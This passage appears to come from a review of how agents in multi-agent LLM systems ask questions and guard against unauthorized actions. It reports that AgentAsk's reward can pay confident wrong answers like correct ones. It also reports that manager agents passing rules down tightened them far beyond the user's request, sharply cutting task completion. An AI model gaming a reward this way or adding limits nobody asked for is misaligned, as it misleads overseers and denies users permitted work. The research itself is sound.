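Before this exchange, a perfect answer from the user was worth 8 points to the worker. The worker now calculates that one is worth only about 0.7 points, less than the 1-point penalty for asking, so it doesn't ask the user and opens the wrong box four times in ten. If the manager had said it didn't know, the worker's confidence would have stayed at 0.6 and it would have asked the user.

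AgentAsk's usefulness reward has the same weakness. A confident wrong answer can earn the same +1 as a correct one because it leaves no visible need for another question. The table's figures for questions that settled an error also have this problem, since they are based on whether a follow-up was needed, not whether the answer was true. Only the reward for the final answer can correct this during training, and in real use a team usually has no answer key.

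An agent should send a question to the source of the information it doubts. For example, a worker that doubts a figure another agent calculated should ask that agent. If it is unsure what the user asked for, it should check the original request rather than rely on an intermediate agent's account of it.

Xu and colleagues tested two safeguards against actions the user hadn't authorized. In one, a separate agent drew up rules from the original request, and the system checked every action against them. In the other, each agent passed the rules to the next and could tighten but not loosen them. Checking against the original request reduced unauthorized actions with every model and lowered task completion by only 1.6 points overall. Passing the rules from agent to agent eliminated unauthorized actions but lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. The manager agents couldn't foresee what later agents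 would need, so they tightened the rules far beyond what the user had asked for.

A copy of the request doesn't help if the user left out the detail, or if the agent that extracts the rules misreads the request. In Chen and colleagues' study, a program that enforced an extracted list of requirements led to slightly more violations than a JSON briefing with no check for two of the stronger models, because the list was sometimes wrong.

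In such cases, the question has to go to the user, and asking matters most before an action that nobody can undo. Chen and colleagues recommend showing the user any requirement that authorizes such an action, next to the words it came from, and asking for confirmation before the handoff, but they haven't tested this step. Xu and colleagues' system also asks for confirmation when the rules leave an action in doubt, but in the main experiments a program approved every request. How carefully people would answer and how many questions they would tolerate are still unknown.
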